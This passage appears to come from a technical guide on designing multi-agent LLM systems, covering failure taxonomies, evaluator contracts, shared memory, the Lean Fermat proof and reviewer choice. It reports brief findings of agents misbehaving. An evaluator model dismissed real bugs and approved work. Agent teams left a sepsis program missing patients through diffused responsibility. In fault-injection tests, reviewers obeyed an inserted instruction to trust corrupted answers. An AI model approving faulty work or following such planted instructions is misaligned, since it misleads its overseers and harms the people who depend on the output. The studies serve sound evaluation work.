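The taxonomy's individual failure modes only weakly support the claim that bad specifications cause most failures. People often cite the taxonomy for that claim, and an earlier version of the paper called the first category "specification issues". An agent that breaks the task's requirements was given requirements, so clearer wording may or may not help. In one case, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepted standard move notation, and the finished program took pairs of coordinates instead. Repeated steps, the most common failure mode, may come from the model or the harness as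 much as from the assignment.

A completion test is most relevant to two kinds of failure, failing to recognise when to stop and stopping too early, which together make up 18.6% of failures. Missing, incomplete and incorrect checks account for another 17.3%. For instance, ChatDev's reviewer approved a chess program that didn't enforce the rules of chess, after checking little more than whether the code compiled. A test that required the reviewer to try several illegal moves would have exposed the fault.

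Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev, using GPT-4o on a set of small programming tasks. Clearer role instructions, which among other things stopped junior agents from making decisions that belonged to their superiors, raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. In another version, work ended only when a senior agent confirmed that the others had dealt with all the review comments, or the system reached its limit on rounds. That version's success rate was 40.6%, so it still failed most tasks.

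Later work finds the same kinds of failure but doesn't confirm the proportions. Even the original shares changed between versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes earlier figures of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, in the same order. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three forecasting cases with the taxonomy. In one, the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found substantial evidence. In another, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. The third case didn't fit any single mode well.

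*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a separate taxonomy that allows several labels per failure, because causes often interact. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same behaviour occurs in successful runs. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that a small error can spread through several rounds, which makes it hard to tell where it began. For example, a failure that looks like bad checking may have started with a bad assignment.

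### Agreeing on what counts as done

A supervisor can leave some acceptance tests to the specialist and the reviewer. *Harness design for long-running application development*, by an Anthropic engineer (Rajasekaran, March 2026), describes a harness with three roles that builds complete web applications from a request of one to four sentences. The specialist and the reviewer agree on the test before the specialist starts work.

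The planner expands the request into a product specification, which covers what the application should do and the broad technical design. The specification leaves out detailed implementation because a mistake there would carry over into everything built on it. The generator is the specialist that writes the code, and the evaluator is the reviewer. In the first version, the generator worked in sprints, building one feature at a time.

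Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator checked the proposal against the specification, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. One sprint's contract had 27 criteria for a game's level editor. The contract made a general aim testable, but the two models wrote it and no person approved it. If both misread the specification, the evaluator would accept work that met the wrong standard.

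After each sprint, the evaluator operated the running application through Playwright, a program that controls a web browser. It clicked through the features as a user would and tested the database and the interfaces between parts of the program. It then scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the sprint failed if any score fell below a fixed threshold. The summary *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* describes one criterion that required a tool to fill a rectangle when the user dragged the mouse. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag, because the function for filling the area existed but never ran. A reviewer that only read the code could have seen the function and passed the criterion.

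The 27 criteria were useful only because Rajasekaran also tuned the evaluator that applied them. According to Anthropic, the evaluator at first found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments that differed from his own and rewrote its instructions. It still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

The first comparison used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a tool for making retro video games. besthub.dev's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development* reports that a single agent cost about $9 and took 20 minutes, while the full harness cost $200 and took six hours. The single agent produced an editor whose games didn't respond to the player's input. The harness produced a larger application with 16 planned features and playable games, although the physics had faults and a wall blocked one level.

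Stronger models made some parts of the harness unnecessary. An earlier harness repeatedly started fresh agents with a written handover, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context window filled. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6 he also removed the sprints and moved the evaluator from the end of each sprint to the end of the build. He kept the planner, because without it the generator attempted too little.

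The simplified harness built a browser-based music production program in just under four hours, for about $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button changed state without capturing any sound. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do the task reliably alone. That fits the earlier accounting, since there are more errors to fix when fewer candidates are right. Builders should therefore retest each part of a harness when they change models.

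This is a company's case report about its own models, and it lacks the comparison needed to measure the effect of the contract or the evaluator. The post describes one game-maker run with each system, and Rajasekaran judged the results himself. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, so a fair test would also give the single agent $200, either for one longer run or for about 20 attempts with a way to choose among them. The single agent also worked from the raw request, so some of the difference may come from the planner alone. Rajasekaran removed parts of the harness one at a time but published no scores for the resulting versions. The music program doesn't show a saving, because he didn't also build it with the older harness.

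### Who answers for the whole

Every part of a job can pass its own test while the assembled result fails. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), using tasks whose safety and business goals conflict. A single agent built each system, and so did a team of one project manager and eight coders, working from eight separate assignments. The coders shared a folder but couldn't message each other. All agents in a team ran on the same model, one of five from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Most combinations of model and team design had about 30 runs.

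In one task the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant catching 27, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The $1,000 budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so the agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

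With three of the models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation but attract views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A builder can't predict a team's behaviour from how strong the model is, or from how the same model did in a team on another task.

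Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the transcripts for whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. A coder that works only on its assigned module is following its assignment, but this can leave no agent checking the whole program.

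The researchers then changed the team in several ways. One change made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the complete system and could edit any file. Another added a safety document, a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work and gave to every coder. The table shows the average change in safety score from the unmodified team across all five models, and how much of the sepsis gain the three behaviours account for.

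| Change | Sepsis | Gain accounted for by testing, discovery and fixing | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | 74% | +4.3 points |
| Safety lead | +26.4 points | 76% | +1.5 points |
| Safety document | +15.2 points | 6% | +5.3 points |
| Document and lead | +31.8 points | 62% | +8.5 points |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | 84% | +12.4 points |

Using the document and a lead together was the most reliable change. Making one agent the lead gave it a reason to test the complete program and the authority to repair it. The document hardly changed how often agents tested or found harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious in their own modules, which would explain why the combination was more reliable than a lead alone.

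A group chat lets agents raise a problem but doesn't make any of them responsible for solving it. On sepsis, chat's average gain was not statistically significant, but its effect varied widely between models. It raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points, nearly closing its gap, but didn't help Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, chat did better than the lead alone, whose small gain was not significant.

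Three measures did not reliably close the sepsis gap: telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, making coders report concerns to the project manager, and adding reviewers for each subtask, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The contrast between one named lead and eight coders who were all responsible is probably the most useful result for someone writing assignments.

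The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the measured effects. The researchers assigned the team designs at random but only observed the testing and fixing, so those behaviours may not have caused the gains. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the recommender, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap between teams and single agents.

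A program can score higher on safety without being more accurate, for example by treating every patient, which catches every case but ignores the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the target because it shows what the model does when it is responsible for everything. In another test, on consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's, as judged by another Claude model. All of these results come from Claude models.

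In the debt example, the supervisor is responsible for making sure one definition is used throughout. It can do little about a mismatch if it can't reopen a specialist's figure. The limits in the other assignments should therefore let whoever is responsible for the whole change any part.

### A supervisor that assigns nothing

In Station, the research system from Du and Chung, six agents choose their own research directions. Each submits a proposal with a rationale and a timetable, and a Supervisor holds the agent to it for at least 60 ticks, where a tick is one turn for every agent. The Supervisor may not suggest topics or run experiments. A second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes agents review their own work every 50 ticks from the viewpoint of an outside expert. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews, even for agents that run on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8.

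Du and Chung removed both mechanisms from Station and ran it three times on one task, determining whether a game-playing AI forms internal plans. Station recovered 57.9% of a published paper's 11 findings (about 6.4) without the mechanisms, compared with 75.8% (about 8.3) with them. The three runs of the full system ranged from 71.7% to 80.8%.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the two mechanisms because it compares only a system with both and a system with neither. Either the Supervisor or Meta Reflection could account for the entire 18-point difference, each might work only alongside the other, or one might do harm that the other outweighs. Agents stayed with a project for an average of 67.0 ticks in the full system and 55.5 without the mechanisms. The Supervisor's rule should produce this result, but so might the reflection prompts, several of which warn against changing direction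 too soon. After 71.7% of reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or validated their current work, but the Supervisor already required them to do this.

Removing the Supervisor and Meta Reflection also changes which models do the research. Only a GPT agent can become Supervisor, and Station starts with one GPT agent, so appointing that agent takes GPT-5.5 off experiments. Meta Reflection brings GPT-5.5 into every other agent's work. To separate these effects, Du and Chung would need to run Station with only the Supervisor and with only Meta Reflection, preferably more than three times each and on more than one task. They leave separate tests of the components to future work.

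## Choosing what the agents share in memory

An assignment can contain only the information the supervisor had when writing it. Anything the specialists find later has to reach the other agents through messages or shared memory, so the builder has to decide what agents store and how much of it each agent reads. Reading everything uses many tokens and can make the useful facts harder to find, but an agent that reads too little may repeat finished work or miss something it needs.

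### Working state and lessons

Shared memory can hold the working state of the current task or lessons from earlier ones. *G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls these inside-trial and cross-trial memory. In the debt example, the working state includes the definition of total borrowings, the figures found so far and whether the reviewer has accepted each one. A lesson might be that annual reports often list lease liabilities separately from borrowings.

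Working state and lessons from earlier tasks need separate tests. Agents missing a piece of working state may be unable to finish the current job correctly, while agents missing a lesson only have to start from scratch. A lesson also has to fit a task that didn't exist when an agent wrote it. If lessons help agents through a series of household chores, that is weak evidence that specialists working on one report should read each other's notes.

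### How agents write and read each form

The simplest form of shared memory is a full transcript. The harness appends every message and tool result to one record, and every agent receives the whole record each time it runs. No agent has to guess what the others need, but the record grows until it fills the context window.

In a message pool with subscriptions, an agent publishes each message under a label, such as its sender or type, and the harness delivers it only to agents that subscribe to that label. MetaGPT, a framework from 2023, used such a pool for agents that played different roles in a software company. The builder has to predict which messages each agent will need, because an agent never sees a message outside its subscriptions.

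A blackboard holds the current partial solution instead of a stream of messages. Agents watch it and add or revise a part when they can contribute. The idea comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. In Hearsay-II, separate programs posted and revised guesses about sounds, words and phrases.

A task database lists the pieces of work, and a dependency graph records which pieces need which others. For the invented debt job, it might look like this:

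| Task | Depends on | Status | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define total borrowings | – | Accepted | Supervisor |
| 2. Find Northfield's borrowings | 1 | In progress | Specialist A |
| 3. Find the second company's borrowings | 1 | Ready | – |
| 4. Find the third company's borrowings | 1 | Ready | – |
| 5. Compare the three companies | 2, 3, 4 | Waiting | – |

A free specialist asks for the tasks that are ready and gets only tasks 3 and 4, however long the rest of the record is. It claims one by writing its name in that task's row. If two specialists try to claim task 3 at once, the database can accept one claim and reject the other. A shared text file doesn't have this protection, so both specialists might do the same task.

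After a task, a model writes down lessons from the task for later use. There may be thousands of these lessons, few of them relevant to a new task, so the harness searches for the ones to share. It converts the new task's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored lessons with the most similar numbers and adds them to the agents' instructions. An agent usually sees only the lessons this search returns, so it may never see a useful one that is worded differently.

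### The cost of reading everything

Suppose five specialists write 4,000 tokens each and then all read everything. Each reads 20,000 tokens, for a total of 100,000 per round. If they share 400-token summaries instead, each reads 2,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000. Doubling the team quadruples both totals, because there are twice as many readers and each has twice as much to read.

The summaries cost less to process because they leave out 90% of the text, but the writer has to guess which 10% will matter. A summary might give Northfield's debt as $960 million without saying that the figure excludes leases. An agent comparing it with another company's debt would then not see that the two figures were calculated differently.

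A compromise is to share the summaries and let agents open the full documents. If each specialist opens one 4,000-token document, the round uses 30,000 tokens. But agents use the summaries to decide what to open, so they are unlikely to open the Northfield document if nothing in its summary suggests a problem. Facts that must agree across the whole job, such as definitions, dates and units, are safer in fixed fields that agents must fill in for every entry.

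### Two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, but a proof written for mathematicians skips steps that a computer needs to check it. Dozens of agents wrote a simplified version of Wiles's proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced 13 million lines of code and about 6 billion output tokens in 11 days.

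The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab. Still, about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof came from these attempts.

The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for computer-checked mathematics designed at Columbia. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could split a statement it found too hard, and other agents could use the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready to work on. An agent could therefore stop, lose its context and start again without reconstructing the project's history.

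The platform also gave every statement a plain-language description, so agents could search for a result before proving it again. It stored statements and proofs in separate files, which sped up checking and let many agents work without editing the same file. The graph showed which results the final theorem needed. According to Anthropic's technical report, agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof used 29,511 of them.

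Anthropic plausibly credits Prove2Me with solving the coordination problem. But the move to Prove2Me introduced the graph, the search, the separate files and a new harness at the same time, so we can't tell from this project how much the graph alone helped. A researcher also gave occasional instructions about which results to prioritise.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) used one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model. They told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents used a shared Postgres database, a general-purpose SQL database, to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They kept the proofs in a shared code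 repository.

This team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first, and produced a proof a seventh as long. Martin and colleagues chose SQL partly because its transactions can handle 1,000 agents writing at once and partly because Claude could already use it. The database didn't come with a graph of statements, so the agents had to organise the work themselves.

The comparison doesn't show that a plain database is better than Prove2Me, because the second team had a newer model and at least ten times as many agents. It also started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The 60 statements gave it a rough plan, which the first team had to work out as it went along. The second run does show that a strong model can coordinate a very large team through a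 general-purpose store, at least when the team starts with the main milestones.

### Why Lean makes sharing easier

In both runs, Lean was an external checker for every proof and would reject any false proof an agent recorded, so other agents could use a checked theorem without reviewing the work behind it. In most jobs, however, an entry marked as accepted has passed only a model's review.

Lean also removes most of the trade-off between full text and summaries. To use a theorem, an agent needs its exact statement but not its proof, so the statement works as a short summary that omits nothing a later proof needs. In the first run, the average theorem took about 440 lines of code, almost all of which other agents could ignore. A summary of an annual report, by contrast, may leave out a footnote that the writer considered unimportant but the reader needs.

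Lean checks only that a proof establishes its statement, so it would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. An error in an intermediate statement could waste days, but it couldn't make the final theorem false. But in a market report or a medical recommendation, a wrong intermediate claim can lead to a wrong conclusion that looks finished.

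Even with Lean, agents need a reliable plan. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes long projects in which statements drift from their intended meaning and local repairs damage work elsewhere. The system keeps the proof outline, the dependency graph and the official record in one Lean file, which separate agents build, audit, prove and repair.

The Fermat runs are therefore good evidence that shared state can help a large team finish a job, but much weaker evidence that it raises accuracy, because Lean prevented the teams from submitting a false proof whatever memory they used.

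### When information goes missing

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested how teams cope with deliberately introduced faults. In one test, they removed essential constraints or details from what one agent passed to the next, then counted how many of its originally solved tasks a team could still solve.

MetaGPT, which has a shared message pool, still solved more than 90% of them. Camel, in which two agents take turns as user and assistant, solved about 67%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap of about 25 percentage points to the pool, which lets later agents look up what the previous one left out. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) also lists the gap as an advantage of shared message pools.

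The experiment can't support that conclusion because the two teams did different work. MetaGPT wrote short Python functions for the HumanEval benchmark, and Camel shopped on a simulated website. Without any faults, MetaGPT solved 99% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 89% with DeepSeek-V3, while Camel solved 37.8% and 33.0%. The gap could come from the tasks or from other differences between the teams.

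The scoring also favours the team with the easier tasks. Each team tried each task once, and Jia and colleagues measured robustness only on the successes, which were about 95 shopping tasks with GPT-5. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and the team would have failed those tasks on a second attempt even without a fault. A team that solves 99% of its tasks would lose far fewer successes this way. A fair test would run MetaGPT on the same tasks with and without its pool, and repeat the fault-free runs to measure how often successes turn into failures by chance.

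MetaGPT's subscriptions worked well against a simpler problem, faulty message delivery. When Jia and colleagues duplicated messages, sent them in circles or delivered them to the wrong agents, MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of the tasks it had originally solved. Its harness filtered the messages by fixed rules, so the agents didn't have to recognise the fault.

A shared pool that helps agents recover missing facts may also spread false ones. In tests that replaced correct information with plausible errors, MetaGPT kept only 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. With an added instruction to accept other agents' work without question, it kept none.

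That instruction also caused failures in Table-Critic, a team that answers questions about tables and has a reviewer agent judge each answer before other agents correct it. Jia and colleagues told the reviewer to trust the answers, then inserted errors. With DeepSeek-V3, the team still correctly answered 71% of the questions it had got right before, but with GPT-5 it managed only 6%, because the stronger model followed the bad instruction more faithfully. Builders should therefore avoid telling agents that everything in shared memory is correct.

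### Lessons from earlier tasks

*G-Memory* compares memories more directly by testing the same teams on the same tasks with different memories. After each task, its memory system stores the agents' conversation, whether they succeeded, and short insights that a model draws from successful and failed attempts. For a new task, it finds one or two similar past tasks and others linked to them. It then retrieves the related insights, cuts the old conversations down to their key steps, and adapts the result to each agent's role.

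Zhang, Fu and colleagues tried it with three team frameworks. In their AutoGen team, one agent proposes a solution, another checks it and a third carries it out. DyLAN uses three agents that debate and a fourth that ranks them. MacNet connects five agents in a random network, and additional agents pass instructions between them. The table shows the gain in average score across five benchmarks, in percentage points, over the same team without memory. The benchmarks cover household tasks, science experiments, strategy games, question answering and fact checking.

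| Framework | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | +8.9 | +6.8 | +10.7 |
| DyLAN | +7.8 | +7.1 | +6.7 |
| MacNet | +9.9 | +5.5 | +8.8 |

The gains were largest on household tasks, averaging about 13 points, compared with 5 or 6 on question answering and fact checking, probably because household tasks resemble one another. For example, when an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, the memory retrieved an earlier attempt to put a clean egg in a microwave, in which an agent had nearly skipped cleaning the egg.

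The researchers also tested six other memory designs and concluded that most don't help teams consistently. That is true of individual benchmarks, but the averages are more favourable. This table shows in how many of the nine combinations of framework and model each design improved the average.

| Memory | What it keeps | Average improved | Range of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory | Insights and key steps, adapted to each role | 9 of 9 | +5.5 to +10.7 |
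| Generative Agents | Observations and general reflections | 9 of 9 | +1.6 to +5.8 |
| Voyager | Past work, retrieved for each agent | 8 of 9 | −2.2 to +5.3 |
| MetaGPT | Information from the current task only | 8 of 9 | −0.2 to +5.9 |
| MemoryBank | Entries that fade unless reinforced | 7 of 9 | −1.8 to +1.6 |
| MacNet | Final answers from the previous round | 4 of 9 | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| ChatDev | Guidance for each round and past solutions | 2 of 9 | −4.9 to +0.2 |

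The two weakest designs mostly stored finished answers. Zhang, Fu and colleagues suggest that ChatDev's memory did badly because the result of an old task is little help in working out how to do a new one. The MetaGPT design comes closest to testing shared working state, and it helped nearly every time without using any lessons from earlier tasks.

Retrieving more from memory sometimes lowered scores. When the AutoGen team retrieved five similar tasks instead of one or two, its score on household tasks fell by up to 7.7 points. Following the links between past tasks one step further lowered its score on strategy games from 55.2% to 49.8%. Which kind of lesson helped more also depended on the task. With only the key steps from old conversations, the team did almost as well on strategy games as with the full memory, while general insights mattered more for fact checking.

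These lessons were easier to learn than they would be in many real jobs because the memory received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, which separated good examples from bad ones. A company that produces market reports may not find out for months, if ever, which reports were wrong. If it used a reviewer's verdicts as feedback instead, the lessons would repeat the reviewer's mistakes. The three models are also small and old, and a stronger model may not need many of these lessons.

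### Sharing lessons between roles

Lessons that help one agent may not help another. *G-Memory* adapts them to each role, and *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) supports keeping each agent's lessons separate. On a series of coding tasks, it compared a separate memory for each agent, one memory for the whole team, and a mixture of both. Separate memories did best on all three measures. According to the paper, this is because a debugging agent has little use for a procedure learned while dividing up the work, and may misapply it. The result is about lessons, so it isn't evidence against sharing the current state of the task.

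Agents may learn more from each other's experience if it is condensed before it is shared. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a memory shared by several users' agents. Performance was better when each agent condensed its own experience before sharing it than when the shared memory drew directly on raw sessions. The shared store was also smaller and took fewer tokens to build.

*Learning to Share* (2026) applied the same principle to working state, using GPT-5.1. Several teams attempted the same task in parallel and could reuse each other's intermediate steps. A small trained filter chose which steps to add to the shared memory. The filtered memory gave higher accuracy than no shared memory or a memory that accepted every step, and the teams finished sooner than without it. Having a full language model choose the steps was also more accurate than accepting everything, but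 it was slower and less accurate than the trained filter.

### Searching memory or replaying it

An agent can search its memory for relevant entries, reread recent text in full, or do both. Orogat and colleagues compared these methods in four frameworks, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They tested a single agent's memory of long documents and conversations, but agents that share a memory also have to read it in one of these ways.

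| Method and framework | Finding facts | Learning within a session | Understanding long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, LangGraph | 33.2 | 11.4 | 30.4 |
| Search, CrewAI | 21.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Replay, Agno | 19.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Replay, OpenAI SDK (largest window) | 33.9 | 20.7 | 27.5 |
| Both, LangGraph (medium window) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 20.4 |

Combining search and replay worked best for finding facts and for learning within a session, but search alone did better for understanding long texts. Orogat and colleagues suggest that the recent text interfered with the retrieved passages.

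They also conclude that reliable recall depends on search rather than on a larger context window, but their figures don't clearly support this. The OpenAI SDK, which only replays text, recalled facts about as well as LangGraph's search and much better than CrewAI's. Search quality seems to matter as much as whether search is used at all. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences mean little. All the frameworks were poor at replacing outdated facts, which is a problem for the rules on writing to memory.

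Switching to a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, raised the score for LangGraph's search from 30.4 to 46.8 on long texts but only from 33.2 to 33.7 on finding facts. Even a stronger model can't use a passage that the search doesn't return.

Other evidence suggests that agents do better with organised memory than with a long context alone. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. Agents that actively managed a memory completed more than 80% of tasks, compared with roughly 45% for those that relied only on a long context.

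### Evidence from current models

Stronger models don't always make good use of a shared store. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave pairs of agents a task in which each needed values from the other. With GPT-6 Astra and a shared store, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded, and the agents kept searching for a value that could never arrive. With Claude Sonnet 5, sharing the store hardly helped, and pairs succeeded in none of 50 runs in the first implementation and one of 50 in the second.

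Timing was part of the problem, because every agent looked at the shared store at the start, when it was still empty, and the first entry typically appeared one step later. Whether an agent looked again depended on a sentence in its instructions about rechecking. In the comparison that tested this sentence, 100 agents in each implementation never saw their partner's value. For 71 of them in one implementation and 76 in the other, the partner never wrote it. The rest either submitted their answer before the value appeared or never checked again.

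Builders can use the harness to fix both faults. It can require an agent to write its result before it finishes, and notify other agents when an entry they need appears. It can also block a final answer until the agent has read the latest version of everything the answer depends on.

A record of past steps doesn't help an agent that needs to know what others are about to do. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash competed for the same resources at the same time, and 90% of runs ended in deadlock. When each agent had a record of the last three or five steps, the rate was 85% and 90% respectively, which is no clear change with only 20 runs each. These records were private, so a shared list of which agent had claimed which resource might have worked better.

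A shared store can also change which work agents do. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents used a shared forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. According to 冷眸's Chinese summary of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview agents using the forum found 266 flaws with about 27 million output tokens, while those working independently found 21 with about 6.5 million. However, about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, both approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum's main effect was to let agents choose new places to look and develop specialities.

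The same study tested groups in which each agent had only some of the facts needed for a decision. According to 冷眸, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts. Meiklejohn describes a similar result from Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents exchanged the right information but often failed to combine it into a correct answer.

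If all the necessary facts fit in one context window, it is therefore safer for one agent to read them and make the decision. In the debt job, the agent that writes the comparison could read every specialist's entry in full. The job can start with a task table and no retrieved lessons.

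## Choosing the reviewers and combining their verdicts

The builder has to choose which model reviews the specialists' work, how many reviewers to use and what to do when they disagree. The easiest reviewer to set up is a second agent that runs on the specialist's own model with different instructions, but this option also has the longest record of disappointing results.

### When a model reviews its own answers

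Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again, without outside information. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
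|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the answer key, which the experiments used to decide when to stop revising. A system that stops as soon as its answer is right can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so D is zero and accuracy can't fall. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA when the answer key was used this way.

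Another reported gain from self-correction came from incomplete instructions. The task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given words, but the instructions made this clear only at the feedback step. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the first instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. This is another reason to state in the assignment what counts as complete.

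Later results are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a study of 29 open-weight models, self-revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. It did so in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. All five revision instructions compared on the yes-or-no questions lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction did the least harm, while pushing the models to switch their answers added more errors than corrections.

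Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, as the model corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong. But 17.4% is far below the scores usually reported for this model, so many of the corrections may be format effects of the kind Chen and colleagues found. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, also reports significant average gains, which were steadier when the model could use outside resources.

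The type of task explains part of the disagreement. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included SAT problems, in which a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Self-correction helped all five models on these problems, raising Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

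Stav and colleagues report repairs and damage as shares of all questions. R is repairs divided by wrong first answers, and D is damage divided by right first answers. Both are shown here for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Test | Accuracy before | R | D | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT problems | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | 82.9% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 42.0% | 27% | 23% | 47.8% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 16.5% | 19% | 52% | 23.5% |

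All three scores rose, but only the first row looks like competent review. On the expert questions, the model changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because five out of six of its first answers were wrong. If a model that started above about 27% corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, its score would fall.

Stronger models gain less from reviewing their own answers, partly because they already check their work while answering. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". The phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The older models also gained more from a separate self-check.

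### Reviewers from other model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. Their main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the specialist kept producing new answers until the reviewer accepted one.

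The gain was largest when the reviewer came from another model family and smallest when a model judged its own work. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and other models in its family. Even when the reviewer and specialist came from different families, the reviewer accepted more wrong answers if its own solutions resembled the specialist's. This is a correlation, so similarity may not be the cause, but it is a reason to try a reviewer from another family first.

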